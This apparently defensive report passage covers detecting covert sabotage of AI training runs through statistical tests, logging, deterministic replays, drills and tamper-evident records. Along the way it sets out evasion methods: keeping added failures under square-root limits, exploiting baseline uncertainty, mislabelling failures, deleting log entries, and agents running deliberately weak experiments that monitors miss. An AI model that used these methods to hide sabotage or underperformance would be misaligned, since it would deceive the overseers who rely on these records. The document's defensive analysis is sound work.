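$$P(\text{false alarm})+P(\text{miss})\ge 1-\sqrt{D/2}$$

If a test ignores the data and guesses, its false-alarm and miss probabilities sum to 1. If an attacker adds $A=\varepsilon\sqrt{2\lambda T}$ failures over a period $T$, where $\lambda$ is the natural failure rate, no test can bring that sum below $1-\varepsilon$. On the 4,000-server cluster, $\varepsilon=0.1$ allows about eight added failures a year, and even the best test will hardly do better than guessing.

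The proof also shows that if the added packets are themselves Poisson, the total count contains all the useful information, so the packets' exact times don't help the guard. Conversely, if the additions grow faster than the square root, the guard will eventually detect them with a simple count, whatever their pattern.

Similar limits hold in other settings. *Fundamental Limits of Covert queueing under Busy-Period Observations* (2026) considers extra jobs in a queue, which is closer to the case of an insider who wants to slow a shared cluster. The number of jobs that can stay hidden again grows with the square root of the number of busy periods the guard observes. The guard learns at least as much from counting the jobs served as from timing how long the queue stays busy. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (2026) proves a limit for signals hidden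 in noise of known strength and finds that sending them only occasionally doesn't avoid it.

An attacker who knows the CUSUM settings faces a similar trade-off. Ramtin and colleagues find that the most damage an attacker can do before detection grows with the square root of the time between false alarms. For the example cluster, with one false alarm a year, their formulas imply that an attacker does the most damage by raising the failure rate by about 6 percent. Detection then takes 82 days on average, during which the attacker causes about 45 extra failures, compared with about 42 for the 10 percent attack. If the laboratory allowed only one false alarm every four years, the maximum would double to about 90.

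### An unreliable baseline removes the limit

All of this protection depends on knowing the normal rate. Suppose the laboratory's estimate is uncertain by a fraction $c$. The variance of the difference between the actual and predicted counts is then

$$\lambda T+(c\lambda T)^2$$

The first term is ordinary Poisson scatter. The second comes from the wrong baseline and grows with the square of time. The table shows how many extra failures an attacker must cause before the laboratory has an 80 percent chance of detecting them at a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

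| Period | Normal failures | Extra failures, baseline known | Extra failures, baseline uncertain by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 92 | 25 (27%) | 27 (30%) |
| 70 days | 644 | 64 (10%) | 103 (16%) |
| 1 year | 3,358 | 145 (4.3%) | 443 (13%) |
| 4 years | 13,432 | 289 (2.2%) | 1,696 (13%) |

If the baseline is known, the attacker has to keep reducing their share to avoid detection, but with the uncertain baseline that share levels off at about 12 percent, so an attacker who adds 10 percent can continue for years. If the uncertainty is 4 percent or more, the laboratory never reaches an 80 percent chance of detecting that attack, however long it waits.

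An uncertainty of 4 percent in the failure rate would be very good, because even if the rate never changed, 70 days of records would determine it only to within about 3.9 percent. In practice the rate does change, and in one of Meta's research clusters its 30-day average varied about sevenfold within a year.

Research on covert communication reached the same conclusion. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) reports that when noise fluctuates, the amount of information a sender can hide grows in proportion to time, because the guard lacks "a constant baseline of noise for comparison". This holds even if the noise can vary only within fixed limits. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) objects that this kind of result considers only the worst case for the guard. A laboratory that knows how likely different amounts of drift are can calculate its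 chance of detecting interference. The 5 percent column is calculated this way, assuming a bell curve.

Comparing two groups of servers over the same period can cancel some of the drift. If the laboratory randomly divides its servers into two halves, hot weather or a bad driver should affect both about equally. Suppose the attacker's 0.92 extra failures a day all hit one half, and the laboratory tests whether that half has more failures than the other. The test again takes about 70 days, and it works even if the normal rate changes, as long as both halves change together. But an attacker who hits both halves equally leaves no difference to find, as fast16 did by infecting every computer on the network.

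### Missing uranium

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, since a factory that processes uranium can never account for every gram. They have to decide whether a shortfall comes from measurement error or whether someone has diverted material. The US Department of Energy gives the usual formula for material unaccounted for (MUF):

$$\text{MUF}=(PB+X-Y)-PE$$

$PB$ is the amount at the start of the period, $X$ is what came in, $Y$ is what went out and $PE$ is the amount inspectors find at the end. If a plant stores only sealed, countable items, MUF should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. If a plant handles powders and liquids, a nonzero MUF is normal.

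AI laboratories have both kinds of accounts. A deterministic test, such as the one Foreman's group runs after each merge, is like counting sealed items, because any difference means something has changed. Failure counts and final losses are more like measurements of powder, which can differ by chance even when nothing has changed.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary describes a method of stealing nuclear material called "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). The thief removes material, records the true amount that remains and hopes that measurement error is large enough to explain the loss. Inspectors estimate the standard deviation of MUF and usually check whether MUF is more than two or three standard deviations from zero. They also add up MUF over time and look for trends, much as CUSUM does.

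Random errors tend to cancel out over repeated measurements, but a badly calibrated scale gives the same error every time. Suppose the errors in each balance have standard deviations of 2 kilograms (random) and 1 kilogram (systematic), and a thief takes 1 kilogram per period. After 16 periods, 16 kilograms are missing. The random errors add up to a standard deviation of 8 kilograms and the systematic error to 16, for a total of about 18. However long the theft continues, the missing amount stays below one standard deviation of the total error. Uncertainty about the failure rate has the same effect, so a laboratory can't overcome it just by counting failures for longer.

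The IAEA also warns about "MUF tuners", which are unverified entries for waste, discards and losses that a thief can use to move MUF to any convenient value. Labels in a failure log such as "host maintenance" or "unknown" could be misused in the same way if nobody checks them. An insider could file sabotaged jobs under a category that no test covers, and the categories that are tested would look normal.

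Another method is to remove material and falsify the records. The records then balance, so inspectors have to measure the containers. The equivalent in a laboratory would be deleting failures from the log. No statistical test on that log can find the deleted failures, but comparing it with a separate record of the same jobs could.

### From an alarm to a probability

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent doesn't mean that an alarm is 99 percent likely to be right. Suppose one incident in 1,000 is sabotage, and a test flags 90 percent of sabotage and 1 percent of honest incidents. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged incident is sabotage:

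$$\frac{0.001\times 0.9}{0.001\times 0.9+0.999\times 0.01}\approx 0.083$$

Out of a million incidents, the test flags 900 cases of sabotage and 9,990 ordinary failures, so only about 8 percent of the flagged incidents are sabotage. Green and colleagues use the same numbers for a medical test, where a patient with a positive result has only about a 1 in 12 chance of having the disease.

It is easier to add further evidence if we write the rule in terms of odds:

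$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{sabotage})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{no sabotage})}$$

The alarm is 90 times as likely with sabotage as without it, so it changes the odds of sabotage from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 11. Suppose investigators then compare the files used in the failed job with the approved versions. They would find an unapproved change in 80 percent of sabotage cases and 1.6 percent of honest ones, since engineers sometimes forget to record a change. Finding such a change multiplies the odds by 50 and raises the probability of sabotage to 82 percent. Finding none lowers it to about 2 percent.

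| Chance of sabotage beforehand | After the alarm | Alarm and unapproved change | Alarm but no unapproved change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 31% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 82% | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 98% | 16% |

The second piece of evidence has to be independent of the first. A second dashboard that counts the same crashes would probably raise an alarm too, but multiplying by 90 again would be wrong, because the accidental failures that cause false alarms on the first dashboard would also cause them on the second. The file comparison is better because ordinary hardware failures don't alter approved code.

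Nobody knows the right prior probability of covert interference at an AI laboratory. The few public cases can't establish one, and a laboratory with a credible warning about an insider should use a higher prior than one without. The table still shows how strong the evidence has to be for each prior. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, an innocent explanation remains more likely even after both an alarm and an unapproved change.

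### Hospital deaths mistaken for murder

Courts have relied on faulty statistics in cases against nurses. In 2003, a Dutch court convicted Lucia de Berk of four murders and three attempted murders. An expert had testified that the probability of so many deaths and emergencies happening during her shifts by chance was 1 in 342 million. Green and colleagues explain that the expert got this number by multiplying p-values from three hospital wards. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance is at work. Multiplying p-values is a mistake because the product shrinks with each one added, even when nothing unusual has happened. Twenty ordinary results with p-values of one half multiply to about one in a million, so this method would make an innocent nurse look guilty if she had worked on enough wards.

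After correcting this and other errors, statisticians found that the probability might have been as high as 1 in 25. A court acquitted de Berk in 2010. The expert had made some correction for multiple testing. *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* mentions that he multiplied one p-value by 27, the number of nurses on the ward. But this correction couldn't fix biased data or a model that treated all nurses and shifts alike.

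There were also innocent reasons for a high count. More deaths occur in the morning, when more nurses are working. De Berk may also have been more conscientious than her colleagues and so noticed emergencies that would otherwise have gone into the next shift's records. An engineer who watches jobs closely could look suspicious for the same reason, and a senior engineer who runs the largest jobs could look suspicious because those jobs fail most often.

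The choice of which events to count can distort the result even more. Green and colleagues give a made-up example with 16 suspicious deaths on a ward over 15 days. An innocent nurse who works mostly mornings was on duty for ten of them. Accounting for the time of day raises the p-value from 0.017, which looks incriminating, to 0.38, which is no evidence at all. Now suppose the investigators already suspect the nurse, and they make four doubtful judgments, counting two more deaths as suspicious during the nurse's shifts and two fewer at other times. The p-value then falls to 0.031 even with the time of day included, which is low enough to make the nurse look guilty.

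The report therefore recommends blinding, in which the specialists who judge each death don't know whether the suspect was present. A lead investigator keeps that information and later combines it with the specialists' judgments. A laboratory could do the same by having engineers classify its failures before they learn who had access to the affected jobs. It should also use experts from outside the team, because managers may prefer to blame one bad employee for a problem their own decisions caused.

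Ruling out chance isn't enough to prove interference, because there may be other causes. An analysis of the American nurse Jane Bolding's patients found that they were 47.5 times as likely to have a cardiac arrest as other nurses' patients. A witness put the probability of chance at 1 in 100 trillion, but nobody had seen Bolding inject anyone, and a judge acquitted her. In Toronto, a nurse came under suspicion after a cluster of baby deaths, and people realized only later that new latex parts in feeding equipment might have been responsible.

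Counts can still be a good reason to investigate. The British doctor Harold Shipman did murder his patients, and colleagues first became concerned because so many people in his care were dying. An initial police investigation found too little evidence. He was later convicted on evidence that he had given healthy patients lethal doses of sedatives and falsified their medical records. Police had also learned of suspicious changes to patients' wills in his favor. The statistician David Spiegelhalter and colleagues later suggested that monitoring death rates sequentially, with a method closely related to CUSUM, would have raised the alarm years earlier.

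### When the failures look natural

Every test above needs some difference between honest failures and sabotage. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, show how the size of that difference affects the detection delay. Against an attack of fixed size, the delay is roughly the logarithm of the time between false alarms, divided by the relative entropy between the attacked and normal data. As the attacker makes the two distributions more alike, the relative entropy approaches zero, and the delay can become about as long as the time between false alarms, which makes an alarm nearly useless. If the distributions are identical, each day's data are equally likely with and without an attack. The CUSUM score then stays at zero, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 1, so a prior of 1 in 1,000 doesn't change.

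An attacker who can only add failures can't match a known baseline exactly, because additions raise the average, but one who can replace natural failures can leave the average unchanged. Bash and colleagues describe a similar advantage in hiding messages in pictures. Someone who knows a picture's full statistical pattern and can overwrite parts of it can hide an amount of information proportional to the picture's size, so the square-root limit no longer applies. An insider who repairs servers could similarly prevent one natural crash and cause another at a worse time. If a job saves a checkpoint every hour, a randomly timed crash wastes half an hour of work on average, while a crash just before a save wastes almost a full hour. The attacker could nearly double the lost work without adding any failures. A test of crash times would catch a crude version of this, but not an attacker who changed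 the timing of only a few crashes.

The laboratory then has to find out what caused individual failures. The IAEA has a formula for how many items inspectors should check to find at least one that someone has tampered with:

$$n=N\left(1-\beta^{1/d}\right)$$

Suppose an attacker caused 20 of a laboratory's last 1,000 failures. Even if engineers knew the baseline perfectly, they could not detect the attack from the total, because 20 extra failures are well within one standard deviation. But if they choose 140 of the 1,000 failures at random and trace each to its cause, they have a 95 percent chance of examining at least one that the attacker caused.

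This works even if the attacker has copied the natural distribution perfectly, because it doesn't depend on the total. But the engineers have to recognize sabotage when they see it. If they would recognize it only half the time, they need to trace about 280 failures. If they stop investigating as soon as a restart fixes the job, even tracing all 1,000 won't help.

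## The records a laboratory would have to keep

Engineers can trace a failure to its cause only if they save the evidence before restarting the job. Wan and colleagues report that a plain restart fixed 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance. The recovery software treated these as temporary faults, such as a network link that had briefly dropped, and resumed training. A laboratory that wants to know the causes has to decide in advance what to log, what to store and who may change the records.

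### What to log at each layer

The table gives a minimum specification. Its retention times are proposals, because no published standard sets them.

| Layer | Events to log | Denominator | Cause codes, besides "unknown" | Published times to diagnosis | How long to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization | loss spikes under a fixed rule, rollbacks, skipped batches | all steps computed, including discarded ones | data, optimizer state, rounding, settings, chip fault | few published | logs permanently, some checkpoints until the next model is finished |
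| Hardware | crashes, hangs, slowdowns, wrong results, replaced machines | server-hours, by chip type and age | component, firmware, network, cooling | minutes to several days | logs permanently, detailed telemetry for a year |
| Software | bugs, reverted changes, failed comparison tests | code changes deployed, and hours of use | own code, shared library, configuration | 2 days to over 18 years | permanently |
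| Research direction | every idea tried, including abandoned ones | ideas proposed, under a written definition | idea doesn't work, poor tuning, faulty code, stopped early | up to 2 years (Muon) | permanently |

To calculate a failure rate, a laboratory has to record the denominator as well as the failures. If it counts loss spikes in discarded branches, as the K2 team did, it must also count the training steps in those branches. For failed research ideas, the denominator is the number of ideas tried, so the laboratory has to define what counts as one idea before the experiments begin.

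The records should split "unknown" into several codes. A failure that nobody investigated provides little evidence for or against interference, while one that engineers studied for a week without finding the cause is more worrying. Failures that engineers traced to a machine but couldn't explain need a third code. The symptom, location and cause also need separate fields, so that a symptom such as a watchdog timeout isn't recorded as a cause, as it was in Meta's table.

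To measure time to diagnosis, the laboratory should record when each problem began, when someone noticed it, when someone located it and when someone explained it. Unsolved cases must stay in the log with their current age, because dropping them would make diagnosis look faster than it is.

Text logs are small enough to keep permanently, which matters because an explanation can take more than 20 years to emerge, as the fast16 case shows. Telemetry takes up more space. Salpekar and colleagues describe a tool that records communication between GPUs, usually producing less than 1 megabyte of data per GPU, and holds it only temporarily in the servers' memory. If Meta saved 1 megabyte per GPU at each of the roughly nine daily interruptions on 32,000 GPUs, it would need about 105 terabytes a year.

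### A sample incident record

This invented example shows a loss spike that engineers could locate but not explain. The run uses deterministic training on 4,096 GPUs.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Symptom | loss rose from 1.92 to 2.31 at step 118,402 and stayed there |
| Denominator so far | 121,900 steps computed, including discarded ones; 21,000 server-days |
| Detection | automatic loss monitor, after 20 steps |
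| Automatic response | rollback to step 118,250; server 317 replaced because its network link had dropped an hour earlier |
| Changes in the last 24 hours | data-loader update 5521, approved |
| Replays with the original servers | spike returned in 2 of 2 |
| Replays without server 317 | spike returned in 0 of 2 |
| Replays with server 317 but without update 5521 | spike returned in 2 of 2 |
| Location | server 317 |
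| Cause | unknown: located, not explained |
| Checks so far | vendor's diagnostic test passed; firmware not yet inspected |
| Times | began 02:10, noticed 02:20, located 11:00, unexplained after 19 days |
| History of the cause label | "network fault" (software, day 1); "unknown" (two engineers, day 2) |
| People and programs with access | sealed until the engineers had chosen a cause label |
| Evidence kept | checkpoint, data order, telemetry, copy of server 317's firmware and disks |

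Without the replays, the laboratory would have counted this incident as a network fault. The engineers chose their label before they saw the access list, as in the blinded reviews of hospital deaths.

At about 29 seconds per step, these six replays would have occupied the whole cluster for more than eight hours. A laboratory could therefore replay only a sample of its failures and those that look especially strange.

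### Keeping a run replayable

To replay part of a run, engineers need an earlier checkpoint, the order of the data, the code, the settings and the random seeds. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a full record might include the parameters before and after every step, along with the gradients and the optimizer's averages, but they expect this to create major storage problems.

A rough calculation supports them. At the size Foreman measured, about 11.6 bytes per parameter, one checkpoint of the largest K2-Horizon model takes up about 4.35 terabytes. The run had 450,000 steps:

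| Checkpoints kept | Number | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| every step | 450,000 | about 2 million terabytes |
| every 250 steps | 1,800 | 7,800 terabytes |
| every 5,000 steps | 90 | 390 terabytes |

With deterministic training, the laboratory can keep only the 90 checkpoints and recompute the others when it needs them. Before it deletes a checkpoint, it should save the checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the data. A common type is 32 bytes long, so hashes for all 1,800 checkpoints would fit in 58 kilobytes. If a recomputed checkpoint has the same hash as the deleted one, the two are almost certainly identical.

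ByteDance can already save a checkpoint at every step while slowing training by less than 0.9 percent. But its system is meant for quick restarts, so it keeps reusing the same memory buffers. An investigator would need checkpoints that last much longer.

Some methods for surviving hardware failures make replays harder. Meta's new system for 100,000 GPUs divides the cluster into groups that each train a copy of the model. If one group fails, the others continue without it, so the amount of data per step varies. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google's training run also continued on fewer chips after a failure. The laboratory therefore has to log which machines took part in each step and which data they processed.

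Replays can also narrow a fault down to one machine. When its other tests don't find the fault, ByteDance runs a smaller version of the job on separate groups of machines, then regroups them and runs it again. Suppose 24 machines are numbered 0 to 23. If the group with machines 12 to 15 fails in the first round and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails in the second, the suspect is machine 13, the only one in both groups. This works if there is one bad machine and its fault returns during the replays. Only 1.23 percent of failures in the 19 jobs required this method.

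### Exact comparison and its cost

Two runs with the same inputs can give different results because computers round their numbers, which makes the order of additions matter. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 32-bit arithmetic, where $(10^8+10^{-6})-10^8$ gives 0 but $(10^8-10^8)+10^{-6}$ gives the correct $10^{-6}$. In the backward pass of attention, many parts of a GPU add their results to the same total in whatever order they finish, unless deterministic software fixes the order.

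After a manual restart, ByteDance sometimes tests code changes by going back a few steps and checking that the new loss curve matches the old one bit for bit. The company also keeps all code changes in a database, so an investigator can find out what changed at each restart.

Without determinism, a comparison needs a tolerance. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) points out that rounding makes results differ even on correct hardware. An attacker could try to stay within that tolerance, and a small difference in loss doesn't always mean that models perform similarly. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, reports that models trained with different versions of the same operations had losses within 0.001 of each other, but their benchmark scores could differ by more than 5 points. Some of that gap may have been ordinary variation between runs.

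Determinism used to be expensive, and sometimes still is. *FoldAttention* (2026) cites losses in speed of up to 38 percent for FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, and up to 25 percent for its successor. Qiang and colleagues made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast by rearranging the work. Meituan's own version reached 95 percent of the speed of the non-deterministic one. These figures are for attention, which is only part of a training step. If the affected calculation takes up a share $f$ of the step and loses a fraction $c$ of its speed, the whole step takes longer by

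$$f\left(\frac{1}{1-c}-1\right)$$

If $f$ is 15 percent, a 38 percent loss of speed makes training take about 9 percent longer, which adds nearly three days to a 30-day run. Meituan's 5 percent loss adds only 0.8 percent, or about six hours.

Another operation, which collects gradients, ran up to 50 times slower in its default deterministic form until Meituan's engineers redesigned it to remove the slowdown. Meituan then trained its model deterministically on tens of thousands of chips, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also reports deterministic training with minimal loss of speed. Slower training is therefore no longer a good general reason to do without exact comparisons, though a smaller laboratory may lack the engineers to write such software.

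*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) got bit-for-bit identical results from finished models after fixing the chip model, the software versions, the number format and the way the model was split across chips. A laboratory would have to record at least these conditions for training too. Some legitimate improvements change the order of additions, so they can't pass a bitwise test as they stand. For these, *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes comparing the new code with a trusted reference version and tracking down each source of difference. The laboratory should log every exception, because an insider could pass off interference as rounding error.

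### Checking a run by recomputing parts of it

Google's engineers immediately repeat any step with suspicious measurements and compare intermediate results from each chip. This finds a bad chip within minutes, whereas the search could take many hours in Google's earlier runs. During the Gemini 2.5 training, they repeated about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of these repeats revealed real hardware corruption, so the large majority of suspicious steps had some other cause. At these rates, a million steps would include 2,500 repeats and 150 cases of corruption.

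A quiet error may not look suspicious enough to trigger a repeat. Ma and colleagues propose adding one spare group of machines that repeats a different group's work at each step and compares the gradients. With 128 groups, this adds about 0.8 percent to the computation and checks each group once every 128 steps. The check takes at most 128 steps to catch a machine that is always wrong, but an average of 128,000 steps to catch one that errs in only one step out of 1,000.

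A laboratory could also recompute randomly chosen segments of the run. Suppose the largest K2-Horizon run consists of 1,800 segments of 250 steps, and someone tampered with 90 of them. By the sampling formula that nuclear inspectors use, the laboratory has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 90 if it recomputes 59 segments, or 3.3 percent of the run. For comparison, about 4.5 percent of the steps Google computed for Gemini 2.5 were repeats or rollbacks for debugging. If someone tampered with only 18 segments, the laboratory would have to recompute 276 for the same chance of finding one.

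Random checks are poor at finding a single act of sabotage. Each recomputed segment starts from a recorded checkpoint, so if someone damages the model once, all later segments can still match the records. Engineers would have to replay the segment in which the damage occurred to find it.

The recomputation also has to run approved code on separate machines. A mismatch then means something other than that code affected the original run, such as a bad chip or an unapproved change. If the results match, the approved code itself could still be harmful, as with SmolLM3's seed bug, which would have passed this test every time.

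### Drills with planted faults

A laboratory can't know how good its detection tools are until it tests them on faults whose causes it knows. Meta planted about 1,500 failures in a drill, enough to bring the margin of error on its tool's 97.8 percent success rate below one percentage point. In the remaining cases, the tool included the right server in a short list of candidates. But every planted fault made the job hang, so it was obvious to the engineers that something was wrong. Each job also used only hundreds of GPUs.

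A drill for subtle damage would need faults that let training continue, such as a wrong seed, a slightly distorted gradient or a badly tuned baseline. The most important result would be the share of faults that staff detect at each level of damage. A laboratory might find that it usually notices a 1 percent increase in the loss but almost never a 0.2 percent increase. It should also measure how long staff take to find a fault, whether they identify the right cause, and how often they raise an alarm over an untouched run.

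Such a drill can't be nearly as precise as Meta's, because each trial requires a training run. If staff found 16 of 20 planted faults, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent. Altenbernd and colleagues kept costs down by using small models and repeated their fault experiments 12 times for the smallest but only three times for the largest. They tested an automatic detector against one known kind of fault, whereas staff in a realistic drill wouldn't know what to look for.

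Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government fund exercises in which specialists attack AI companies' systems. The attackers would start with full access and knowledge of the defenses, then lose some of these advantages in each round. This would show how much protection is enough to stop them. Attacks on the training process would target copies, which is less realistic, because a mistake in a real run could waste millions of dollars.

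The laboratory also has to keep drills out of its normal statistics. Someone outside the engineering team should hold a sealed list of planted faults and remove them from the counts afterward. The list would also stop a real saboteur from claiming that an attack was part of a drill.

### Predictions and repeats for research ideas

Before each experiment, researchers should write down how likely the idea is to work and how large the benefit would be. This prediction is the best substitute for a bitwise test, which cannot show whether a research idea was worth trying. The entry should also define success and state how much effort will go into tuning the new method and the old one. Colleagues should make their own predictions, because a saboteur could honestly give a bad idea a low chance of success.

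Suppose a researcher tries 20 ideas and colleagues give each a 30 percent chance. On average, six should succeed. If the outcomes are independent and the predictions are accurate, the chance of one success or none is

$$0.7^{20}+20\times0.3\times0.7^{19}\approx0.008$$

A researcher's record looks suspicious if their ideas fail so often that the probability of doing this badly by chance is only about 1 percent. But in a laboratory with 100 such researchers, roughly one would do this badly by chance alone. The colleagues who predicted each idea's chance of success may also be too optimistic, so the laboratory should first check how often ideas with a predicted chance of 30 percent succeed across all researchers.

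Rejected ideas need a different check, because a saboteur could report a good idea as a dead end and nobody would look at it again. The laboratory could choose some rejected ideas at random and ask other people to repeat the experiments with their own code. If 10 of 200 rejections were wrong, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of the 10 about two times out of three. Each repeat would need enough runs to distinguish a real improvement from chance. The repeats would also reveal honest mistakes, such as the agents' early rejection of SOAP, and so let the laboratory measure how often these occur.

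Running the original files again isn't enough, because it will reproduce any bug in the original code. *Finite-Horizon Fisher Memory in Two-Sided Power-Bounded Recurrent Systems* (2026) similarly tells readers that they can use hashes to verify the released files but shouldn't mistake this for an independent repetition.

### Who can change the records

All these records are of little use if a saboteur can edit them. One protection is to link the entries of a log through hashes:

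$$h_i=H(h_{i-1},r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the new entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous fingerprint and $H$ is the function that calculates the next one. If someone changes an old entry, all later fingerprints change. The laboratory can regularly send the latest fingerprint to a system that the training staff can't access, and anyone can then check the log against it. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend write-once storage and requiring more than one person to approve changes to datasets. They acknowledge that such measures slow people down, which is one reason companies avoid them.

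Hashes can't expose an entry that was false from the start, or a failure that never reached the log. To catch these, the laboratory needs a second source of records, such as power meters, network switches or the program that assigns jobs to machines. If that program counted 312 restarts and the failure log contains only 305, the laboratory has to explain the other seven.

A laboratory should scrutinize its recovery software as closely as its staff. At ByteDance, this software removes machines, restarts jobs and can undo code changes without waiting for a person. Someone who altered it could make training less efficient and have the software record a false reason. Wan and colleagues found a similar problem that happened by accident, when a diagnostic tool removed a limit on the GPUs' clock speed and unexpectedly made them run slower. A separate system should therefore log the recovery software's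 version and decisions, and people should check a sample of them.

AI agents that write code or run experiments should be able to add entries to the records but not change or delete them. They also shouldn't have the final say on what caused a failure in their own code. OpenAI already uses other AI systems to monitor some of its models' work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. These systems look for signs of unauthorized access, destructive behavior and similar problems, and the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. Such monitoring might catch an agent that deletes a log, but it could miss a deliberately weak experiment, because that could involve no forbidden action.

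Even good records don't help if nobody reads them. Banerjee writes in a separate blog post that AI developers may be moving too fast to check the data they save. A laboratory could assign someone outside the training team to compare the records every week.

### What laboratories disclose, and whether to pool it

Companies have published some failure data voluntarily, but in forms that are hard to compare. Meta gives a table of causes, ByteDance mostly counts symptoms, and Google reports percentages of steps without the number of steps.

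OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, addresses legal duties concerning catastrophic risks under a California law and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed, in some cases only internally, so most training failures would fall outside it. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* also describes OpenAI's plan for safety incidents, in which response teams assess the root cause and the extent of the harm. A laboratory could use a similar procedure for unexplained training failures.

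Pooling records would help most with rare faults. At ByteDance's rate of silent data corruption, a laboratory with 10,000 GPUs would need about 2.2 years to observe 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 percent. Ten such laboratories together would need 11 weeks. They could also warn each other about shared problems that might otherwise look like an attack, such as the firmware bug that disabled Meta's drives.

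A pooled average could still be misleading, since even Meta's two clusters of the same design had failure rates that differed by a factor of 2.8. But pooled data would also show how much failure rates vary among healthy clusters, which a laboratory with only one cluster can't learn by itself. The laboratory would then know how far its own rate could be from the average without being cause for alarm.

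Banerjee and Aarne propose a center where AI companies, data center operators and US security agencies would share information about threats. They warn that existing exemptions from antitrust law may not cover sharing information about attacks specific to machine learning, and want the government to protect companies that share it. The companies already have an information-sharing agreement through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but it lacks government participation and these legal protections.

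Companies have good reasons to hesitate before sharing these records. Failure counts and their denominators could reveal how many chips a company has and how long it trains its models. Collecting comparable data also takes staff time. An attacker could use precise baselines to decide how much damage to cause without standing out, and a list of faults that staff missed in drills would be even more useful to them.

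These risks differ by type of data. Much about average failure rates is already public, so sharing them in ranges and after a delay would probably give attackers little help. Alarm thresholds and detailed drill results should stay secret. Banerjee and Aarne similarly want the results of their proposed exercises classified, with only anonymized lessons going to other companies. Confirmed cases of sabotage would be the most valuable data for the pool but may be the hardest to get because, as Banerjee notes, victims don't like to admit that someone compromised their systems.
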